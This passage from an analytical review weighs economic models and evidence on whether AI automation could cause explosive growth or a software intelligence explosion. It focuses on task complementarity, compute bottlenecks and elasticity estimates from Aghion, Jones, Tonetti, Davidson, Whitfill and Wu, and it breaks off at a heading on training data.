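Here α is the automated share of tasks in goods production, β is now the automated share in research, and *S* is the number of researchers, with λ measuring how much extra researchers add. The exponent η (eta), which the paper calls σ, measures how strongly ideas raise output. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if

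[η/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)] > 1

The first bracket measures how much more capital the economy eventually accumulates when it has more ideas, and the second measures the eventual effect of more capital on ideas. If their product is above 1, an increase in ideas raises capital enough to produce a larger further increase in ideas. When half the tasks are automated in both sectors and φ = 0.5, the product is 2η, so η only needs to exceed 0.5. If η = 1 and φ = −2, the automated share in both sectors has to exceed three-quarters.

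If tasks are substitutes, with σ above 1, growth in the model can explode without automation, because ordinary capital can replace researchers. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat complements as the natural case. The absence of an explosion so far is reasonable evidence against a high elasticity in the past, but it is as consistent with an elasticity slightly below 1 as with a much lower one.

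An intelligence explosion need not cause an explosion in output. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let an AI system improve its own cognitive ability without limit. If physical tasks are essential and machines get no better at them, output is still limited. If the system also speeds up invention in physical tasks, output explodes as well. But this second result assumes that intelligence can keep raising physical productivity, and they point out that one could equally assume that physical productivity has a fixed maximum.

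Thorstad's premise that one slow component slows the whole process holds in the model if tasks are complements and some of them cannot be automated or improved. The model doesn't show that AI research meets either condition.

### Four obstacles to a singularity

Aghion and colleagues then discuss four reasons why the explosive growth in their examples might not happen. One is that machines may never do every essential task. Growth could still be faster than today, but people would remain a limiting input. Aghion and colleagues take no position on whether AI can eventually do all essential cognitive work, and report that experts disagree.

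Good ideas may also run out. Full automation of research gives an explosion only if φ is above zero, and evidence that innovation is getting harder suggests that it may not be. Innovation is getting harder partly because human researchers need ever longer to learn what their predecessors knew, and an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge might avoid this problem. But if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, machines will have only harder ones left to make.

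This objection is weaker when machines also make goods. In the Cobb–Douglas example, an explosion is possible even with φ = −2, because a growing stock of machines can outweigh the increasing difficulty of discovery. A low φ makes an explosion harder to reach, but rules it out only when combined with other assumptions.

A superintelligent system might also find some tasks almost impossible to improve. Aghion and colleagues give the example of power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and is physically limited by Carnot's theorem, which caps the share of heat an engine can turn into work. If AI made machines infinitely productive at most tasks but could not improve the rest, the rest would determine output. The efficiency limit does not restrict how many plants can be built, however. Aghion and colleagues accept that if machines can do the remaining tasks cheaply and improve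 at them somewhat, growth could still accelerate.

The last obstacle is commercial. Companies invest in research because they expect to profit from an innovation until a better one replaces it. Aghion and colleagues imagine that each innovation needs a machine step that opens up a new technology and a human step that turns it into a product. They argue that as the machine step becomes instantaneous, innovations will replace one another so quickly that nobody will pay for the human step, and growth will fall to zero.

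The equations in the 2017 working version do not support such a strong conclusion. Even if the machine step takes no time, an innovator keeps earning until human researchers finish the next product. As the machine step's duration approaches zero, the equation for the value of an innovation becomes the one in the standard model without AI, where companies invest in research and growth is positive. A faster machine step therefore weakens the incentive to invest without removing it. Aghion, Jones and Jones add that the problem disappears if AI can also do the human step.

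### Faster computers and steady growth

Computing is the paper's main historical example. Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943, made about 500,000 calculations a second. In 2016 the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight reached 90 million billion. Speed had risen by a factor of more than 10^11, or a hundred billion, but economic growth did not speed up. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a similar comparison by Charles Jones, one of the three authors. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

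The comparison proves less than it seems to, because computers have always accounted for a small part of the economy, which limits their effect even when no ceiling exists. In a Cobb–Douglas economy where computers earn 3 per cent of income, a 10^11-fold improvement would raise output by a factor of only 10^(11 × 0.03), or about 2.1. Spread over 73 years, that is about 1 percentage point of growth a year. Nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without computers, either. If other sources of growth were weakening, computers may have prevented a slowdown.

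Computers' share of income provides better evidence that tasks are complements. In a Cobb–Douglas economy with a fixed set of automated tasks, this share would stay constant however cheap computers became. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has fallen to 3.0 per cent since 2000. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, so its price must have fallen faster than its use increased. The model predicts this for complements, although the earlier rise suggests that new uses can outweigh falling prices for a time.

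Past computers could also take over fewer tasks than the AI systems at issue would. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", his term for the tasks that hold back the rest. Defenders of an intelligence explosion expect this to happen, so the history of computing cannot settle their disagreement with him.

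### Uneven progress among suppliers

A more direct test is whether industries innovate less when some of their suppliers fall behind. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, give the electric car as an example. Better software and sensors could not make it practical while batteries were heavy and slow to charge. Once lithium-ion batteries improved enough, they made mass-produced electric cars possible, along with battery-powered drones and other products that few people had foreseen.

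The study covers 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, in five-year periods, and adds 42 other industries from 1987. It measures progress by *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that increases in labour, machinery and materials do not explain. For each industry, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the average productivity growth of its suppliers and the variance, which measures how unevenly that growth was spread. They weighted each supplier by its share of the industry's spending on inputs.

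For a given average, industries with more uneven suppliers grew more slowly. The estimated coefficient on the variance was −0.744, with a standard error of 0.121, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In the authors' preferred estimate, doubling the variance goes with productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points lower. The variance across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, largely because productivity grew faster in computers and electronics than in other industries. If the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, they calculate, manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007.

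A shock that hit an industry and its suppliers at the same time could create a misleading correlation, so the authors predicted American suppliers' progress from progress in the same industries in France, Germany and Britain. This gave a coefficient of −0.902, close to the −0.876 from ordinary regression on the same industries, but with a much larger standard error. They also checked whether uneven future progress among suppliers was associated with slow growth today, which would have suggested a spurious relationship, and found no sign of it. Patents showed a similar pattern. When they left out computers and electronics, the coefficient was still negative but much less certain, at −1.231 with a standard error of 0.587.

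The most serious published criticism concerns the data and the timing. *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* argues that the study does not explain the main changes in American productivity growth since the Second World War: the slowdown after the early 1970s, the speed-up in the mid-1990s and the slowdown in the mid-2000s. It traces the problem to the productivity dataset central to the study's analysis.

Some of the main estimates also changed between versions. The April 2023 draft estimates that manufacturing productivity growth would have been 1.1 percentage points higher if the ten fastest-growing industries had grown more slowly and lagging ones faster, with the average unchanged. A research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute puts the gain at 0.6 points. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in the draft that balanced progress would have made growth in 1997–2007 faster than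 in the two previous decades, but in the published abstract they wrote that it would have been about as fast as in those decades. The Gradient's claim that they "confirm" the effect of uneven innovation is stronger than their own description of the magnitudes as "suggestive but far from definitive".

The negative coefficient is still good evidence that industries depend on complementary advances. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, any supplier's improvement helps, so the coefficient doesn't imply that faster progress in one supplier is harmful or that bottlenecks are permanent. They argue that a breakthrough would help most in lagging technologies, and cite the transistor, satellite navigation and the lithium-ion battery as examples. If AI helped engineers improve the lagging technologies, it could remove some of the bottlenecks that its own rapid progress had created.

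### Automation in the United States since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth and project the process forward. Their paper, still a preliminary draft in March 2026, covers the private business sector since 1950 and five industries: agriculture, computers, cars, retail and software. It extends the model of Aghion and colleagues by letting machines and workers improve at different rates on different tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks in the extended model is 0.3.

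To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

Combining these figures with official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. They also calculate that if machines had kept improving at this rate but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred. The tasks that people still did would soon have limited output, however much machines improved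 at the others.

Automation's contribution to growth depends on whether one counts the improvement of machines after they replace workers. In the model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reproduces an earlier abstract in which machines improved at least 5 percentage points faster than workers across sectors, on a slightly different definition. The March version gives a gap of at least 3 points.

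The weakest part of the study is that it treats ChatGPT's estimates of automation as data. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate that ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the main finding would almost vanish. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the classification many times to measure its uncertainty, but ChatGPT could give consistent answers and still be wrong about how American offices and factories worked in 1957. The result is less sensitive to the elasticity. With σ = 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have reduced productivity growth by at least 57 per cent.

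### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti first consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at part of the economy overnight. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. Doing all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ = 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if σ = 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which now accounts for a third of output, would raise output by less than a fifth if σ = 0.3 and by half if σ = 0.5. If σ = 0.75, output would more than triple.

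These calculations hold the amount of all other work fixed, as if workers stayed at their old tasks. Half of the workforce would then have nothing to do. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula with σ = 0.3 would give a gain of about 48 per cent. That is more than twice the gain when workers stay put, but still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

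The longer simulations let growth and automation feed each other. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in production and research, and higher output pays for more research. Ideas also become much harder to find as knowledge accumulates, with φ set at −2. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds:

- If machines improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth.
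- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

At the slower speed, growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 per cent of them for ever. Growth eventually explodes or fades depending on whether the last tasks are automated, but this has little effect while people still do many other tasks.

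The very long run is much less certain. Whether growth explodes depends on a measure of feedback similar to the product in the Cobb–Douglas condition. This measure is 2.06 at computer-industry speed and 0.95 at the slower speed, just below the threshold of 1. At 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19 per cent a year, whereas at 0.90 it would reach only 9 per cent. Under the paper's approximate formula, raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 1.75 per cent a year would be enough to cross the threshold, and ChatGPT's labels are far too imprecise to distinguish between those rates. The forecast of slow acceleration this century is more certain, because growth takes many decades to approach its long-run rate on either side of the threshold.

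Critics mostly dispute the assumed speed of automation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and so forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario of the version discussed there. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth.

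The objection about speed is strong. In the simulations, machines improve along a smooth curve fitted to seventy years of history and gradually take over tasks as they become cheaper than workers. The computer-industry scenario is faster but follows the same pattern. In neither scenario does a single kind of system become able to do most cognitive work within a few years, as many AI researchers predict. Jones and Tonetti show that even rapid automation can take decades to produce an explosion, but they do not show that automation must proceed task by task at a historical pace.

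Their elasticity of 0.3 comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. One review found a mean of 0.3 across many studies, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard such figures as upper bounds for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. Any ceiling depends heavily on the value chosen. With nine-tenths of tasks automated and workers free to move, the ceiling is 27 times the unautomated level at σ = 0.3 and more than 2,000 times at σ = 0.7. None of these studies measured how well computing power can replace researchers inside an AI laboratory, where the elasticity could be quite different.

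## Computing power for experiments

AI laboratories use most of their research and development computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of this compute at OpenAI in 2024. The other nine-tenths was *research compute*, used for training that did not directly shape any public product. The ceilings given earlier for partly automated research left this input out, although *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that it could be a strong complement to researchers' work.

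Sceptics think a shortage of research compute would stop a software intelligence explosion. Researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they have to test it, which takes compute. Suppose a laboratory automates its researchers but gets no new chips. At first, the automated researchers can get more out of the existing chips by designing better experiments and dropping failures early. After that, the number of useful experiments per month stops growing. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows.

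More chips would meet this objection, whereas Trammell's limit on parallel work would remain however many chips a laboratory had.

### An elasticity from American factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts the objection in economic terms. Epoch's earlier work had found a software-only explosion about as likely as not, assuming that researchers' effort was the only input. Epoch now considers that assumption most likely wrong. Of the kinds of software it has studied, AI has the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both at roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch concedes that this match does not show how far researchers could make up for a lack of compute. It also observes that programmers have automated much of their own work over the decades, with code libraries and lately with language models, and that research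 has not exploded as a result.

Epoch knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution in AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, Epoch expects a software-only explosion to fizzle out before efficiency improves tenfold.

Tom Davidson works out what such elasticities imply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses the CES formula from the growth models, with two inputs:

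*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is research compute and *L* is cognitive labour, the thinking work that people or AI systems do. All three equal 1 today. Davidson gives the inputs equal weight, so α = 0.5. If ρ is negative, compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, only the compute term remains:

maximum speed = 0.5^(1/ρ)

An elasticity of 0.7 means ρ = 1 − 1/0.7, or about −0.43, which gives a ceiling of about 5 times today's speed. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets 6. The economic estimates of ρ he has heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings between about 2 and 100.

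The table applies the same formula to finite amounts of labour. Each entry is the speed of progress, as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.43 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
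| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. The weight on compute, α, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when compute grows by 1 per cent, at today's mix of inputs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts α at about two-thirds, based on compute's share of research spending. With σ = 0.7, that lowers the ceiling from 5 to 2.6, while a weight of one-third would raise it to 13.

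Epoch's "less than an order of magnitude" is a limit on total improvement, not on speed. Davidson says he is not sure how Epoch got that figure. If algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, normally triples each year, five years of progress in one year would be a 243-fold improvement. Epoch's figure makes sense only if ideas also get harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces, a laboratory working at the fivefold ceiling from the first day would improve efficiency about 6.5-fold in one year and 12-fold in two.

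### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI research. Economists typically estimate these elasticities in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. A software intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. In the table, ten times the labour gives speeds of 2.4 and 3.2 for elasticities of 0.7 and 1, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. With 100,000 times the labour, the speeds are 5 and 316. This is a good reason to distrust Epoch's number, but not to expect a higher one, since the true elasticity could just as well be lower. Davidson's separate argument for higher values is that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because producers reorganise around whatever is plentiful.

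He also points out that the factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That is already above the ceiling for equal weights and σ = 0.7, even though the hypothetical company has hired nobody and bought no chips. Either the researchers overestimated the value of talent or the borrowed elasticity is too low for AI research, and eight guesses are too few to tell which.

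In the formula, however, an increase in *L* has the same effect whether it comes from more researchers or better ones. Better researchers can exceed the ceiling only if they get more out of each experiment. They might, for example, know which ideas are worth testing. If one tested idea in ten works today, perfect selection would raise the yield tenfold, and any further gain would have to come from better ideas. Faster thinking shortens the time between experiments but does not change the experiments themselves.

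Davidson argues more directly that the ceilings are implausibly low. He imagines adding trillions of superintelligent researchers to a laboratory and asks how fast its algorithms could improve. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the software and think of better algorithms. He finds it implausible that the maximum is below 10 times today's speed, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

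Davidson's comparison with factories is convincing, because a manufacturer of washing machines has no clear equivalent of testing an idea on a small model first. But he gets his range for ρ by starting from a judgement about how fast research could go, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and working back to the elasticity. He doesn't measure the elasticity, so it can't serve as evidence for that judgement. He accepts that a sceptic could hold that the maximum speed is low.

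He infers that compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion, when cognitive labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution. The table supports this at the lower end of that range, but at a thousand times, progress is 10 times as fast as today with ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast with ρ = 0, a large difference.

### Experiments near the frontier

Davidson also disputes that the scarce input stays fixed. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Software progress could therefore increase both the number of automated researchers and the number of experiments. If both doubled, research effort would double too, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Whether progress kept accelerating would then depend only on how quickly ideas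 got harder to find.

The sceptic can answer that small experiments are not enough, and that progress depends on the number of *near-frontier experiments*, those close in size to a laboratory's largest training runs. Davidson gives the example of an experiment that uses 1 per cent of the laboratory's compute. A laboratory with fixed compute can run at most a hundred of these at a time, however efficient its algorithms become. Better algorithms make each experiment more informative about models of today's capability, but they also raise the capability of the frontier models that researchers are trying to learn about. A laboratory could instead use better algorithms to train models of today's capability with less compute, but this would give it more AI systems rather than more capable ones.

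Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the compute. He also notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run has fallen significantly over the past ten years. He argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

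This is his best historical evidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, if near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck, each laboratory is limited by the number it can run itself. A company that expands its experimental budget as fast as its training runs grow can run as many as before, even while the world total falls. Second, the claim that progress has not slowed is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill assume a constant rate of software progress in their estimates, but describe the evidence for it as quite weak.

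The next few years may provide a better test. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that even if laboratories' total compute grows more slowly, they could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. That would leave less compute for experiments while the largest runs kept growing. If algorithmic progress then continued at its usual pace, the sceptic's answer would look much weaker.

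### A probability of 10 to 40 per cent

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion here as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the whole increase would have to come from software.

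If algorithmic efficiency triples in a normal year, a 100,000-fold gain takes about ten and a half years. To meet this definition, progress would therefore have to average more than ten times its usual speed for a whole year. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, that speedup is impossible. With ρ = −0.2, it would require about a thousand times today's cognitive labour from the first day, and more as ideas got harder to find.

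The normal rate is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from a threefold gain a year for the first stage of training alone to a tenfold gain a year for all the methods that go into a model. At the tenfold rate, Davidson's threshold equals only five years of progress.

A few months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gave a much higher probability, about 60 per cent, that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Three years of progress is a far lower bar than five orders of magnitude, so the higher figure does not mean that Forethought had become more confident. A laboratory that met the lower bar could still face a compute ceiling of 5.

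### Two answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' behaviour. They used a standard method from economics, observing how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages and a laboratory responds by using 1 per cent more research compute per employee, the elasticity is 1. It is above 1 if the response is larger and below 1 if the response is smaller.

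The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, for a total of fewer than thirty yearly observations. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Wages come from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

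They fitted two versions of the model. When the inputs are labour and raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so the two are substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. When the inputs are labour and near-frontier experiments, the estimate is −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and near-frontier experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

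The conditions for an explosion depend on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. In Whitfill and Wu's model, as in the growth models, the parameter φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If the elasticity is above 1, automated research becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. Here λ is below 1 if adding researchers leads to duplicated work. If the elasticity is below 1, automated research becomes explosive only when φ itself is above 1. But with φ above 1, human researchers could set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

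The two estimates differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth but the largest training runs need a hundred times as much of it, an experiment that uses 1 per cent of the compute of such a run costs ten times as much as before. Compute took up a growing share of the laboratories' spending over the period. If the input is compute, the laboratories spent more on it as its price fell, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. If the input is near-frontier experiments, they spent more on them even though their price was rising faster than wages, presumably because more researchers could not replace the experiments.

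Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The version with raw compute relies on better data, but adding training compute to the regression lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. If that version were correct, the estimate should not have changed.

This test is weaker than it looks, because its figures for research compute are simply a third of training compute. Training compute is therefore both part of the dependent variable in the second regression and one of the explanatory variables. Any error in it also appears on both sides, so adding it would improve the fit and shift the estimate even if the raw-compute version were true. The elasticity estimate then depends only on how headcount moved with prices. The overlap also explains part of the regression's near-perfect fit, with an R² of 0.98.

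Another problem with the fixed ratio is that it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, although the second version is about that number. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much. Epoch's estimate for 2024, that experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, is far from one to three. The sources may have classified the same runs differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about the ratio, let alone how it has changed since 2014.

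The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when compute prices are calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 makes compute and labour complements rather than substitutes. Taken at face value, with equal weights on compute and labour, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300 times today's speed. That ceiling may be too high to matter in practice, but the estimate does not show that compute and labour readily replace each other.

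By September 2026 Whitfill and Wu had joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the 2025 findings inconclusive. That seems right, because the 2025 study gives no good reason to prefer an elasticity of 2.6 to one near zero. It does identify what would decide between them, which is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

### Gains that depend on scale

Past innovations offer some evidence on how much computing power experiments need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. All were in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He estimated how much computation the developers of each innovation had used and how powerful their hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible even under a cap of eight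 Nvidia H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the total computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

So good ideas can come from very small experiments. But Barnett's estimate counts innovations without weighting them by their gains, and the half that needed more compute may have contributed more than half of the gains. Finding an idea in a small experiment also doesn't establish that it will work in a large model. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were large-scale tests of the ideas they contained.

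Barnett also found that the compute requirements of the resource-intensive innovations double every year. The compute companies own has grown faster, so these innovations have needed a shrinking share of that compute. If automation compressed ten years of progress into one and the trend held, requirements would rise about a thousandfold in that year, with no new chips to meet them. The trend may exaggerate the problem, since researchers with more compute may use more than they need.

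Some algorithmic gains also appear only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over three years, those rates compound to about a 16-fold gain for the largest models and a 3-fold gain for small ones. Part of what looks like software progress therefore depends on ever larger training runs.

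An extreme case from the paper's appendix shows how this could stop a software explosion. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *T* training compute and *C* capability, with

*C* = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

As long as algorithm quality, *A*, is below training compute, *T*, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once *A* passes *T*, they add nothing until the laboratory gets more training compute, so with *T* fixed, capability can never exceed *T*². Automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but the laboratory would not have enough training compute to benefit from them.

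Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the pattern might not last. Companies have been expanding their training runs quickly, so they have had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale, and little reason to look for ones that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. A laboratory that could not get more chips would look for the second kind, as academic groups already do to some extent. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues cannot show how much it would find, because no leading company has yet had to try.

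### Slowing down without a ceiling

Compute could also prevent self-sustaining acceleration without setting any ceiling. Ho and Whitfill analyze this possibility for the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ = 1, starting from the *returns to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Returns above 1 produce accelerating progress if effort grows in step with efficiency, as it would if AI systems did all the research and no other input were needed. Their data for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 imply returns of just under 1, and their estimates from counts of published papers are mostly above 1, with wide margins of error.

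These figures assume that automation multiplies all research effort. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and stays fixed, doubling the number of automated researchers raises effort by only about 26 per cent (2 to the power of one-third). Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1. More researchers would always help, but each round of improvement would speed up progress less than the one before.

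Davidson reaches the opposite conclusion for ρ = 0, writing that the returns are then comfortably high enough for an explosion. The disagreement is partly over how much weight compute deserves and partly over which experiments count. If more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more useful experiments on the same chips, compute is not really fixed and dividing by three is too severe. But efficiency gains don't ease the compute limit in this way if only near-frontier experiments count.

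Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid these unknowns by estimating how much research productivity rises as AI improves. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their calibration, a laboratory with fixed compute and human staff would achieve self-sustaining acceleration if each extra point raised its research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

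The actual figure has so far been lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when coding assistants had no clear benefit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Making engineers four times as productive also speeds up research as a whole by less than four times, because experiments take as long as before.

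They do not rule out acceleration. The response to better models seems to be growing, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code internally had risen 100-fold in six months. But the response should shrink again if experiments become scarcer relative to automated researchers. The calibration gives an average for the past year and a half, so it cannot show which effect will be stronger.

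### What an experiment would have to vary

Spending data can't easily separate the effect of compute from everything else that changed at these companies over a decade, but a controlled trial could. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for such evidence. They suggest that laboratories randomise both the labour and the compute that teams receive, or use AI agents in place of people to save money. It would be cheaper still to ask managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

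The survey would be easy to run, but managers can't guess precisely enough for their answers to show what σ is. With equal weights, doubling the researchers while compute stays fixed raises the speed of progress by 33 per cent if σ = 0.5, by 38 per cent if σ = 0.7 and by 41 per cent if σ = 1. The question about doubling both inputs is more useful, because it measures how much work teams duplicate. If doubling both yields only 60 per cent more progress, the reason can't be a shortage of compute relative to researchers.

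A trial therefore has to change the ratio of labour to compute by much more than a factor of two. AI agents make this affordable for the first time. With a thousand times the labour on the same experimental budget, progress should be 4.5 times as fast if σ = 0.7 and 32 times as fast if σ = 1, a difference large enough to detect with even a rough measurement. The trial would have to count the compute that runs the agents separately from the compute that runs their experiments.

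The size of the experiments must also vary. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. A team limited to small runs might do as well on a small model as a team with a hundred times the compute, then find that half of its improvements disappear in a large one. If most improvements carried over, the raw-compute version of Whitfill and Wu's model would be closer to the truth, while the near-frontier version would be closer if few did. Only a handful of companies could run the full-scale test, which takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

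The closest thing to such a trial so far is METR's work with NanoGPT, the small language model that Trammell also proposed using to test groups of agents. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR let agents spend increasing amounts on speeding up the model's training. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns diminished less steeply for human contributors, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents' curve of progress against spending comes from a single run, and their budget paid for both their own thinking and their experiments, so the result cannot show whether it was more thinking or more experiments that had stopped helping.

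## Training data

If the supply of useful training data grows slowly and nothing can substitute for it, data will limit AI progress however much computing power and cognitive labour a laboratory has. Some forecasts leave out this possibility. *GATE* (2025), a detailed economic model of AI automation, has no data requirements, though its developers suggest adding them to test whether a shortage would noticeably slow automation.

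### What models learn from

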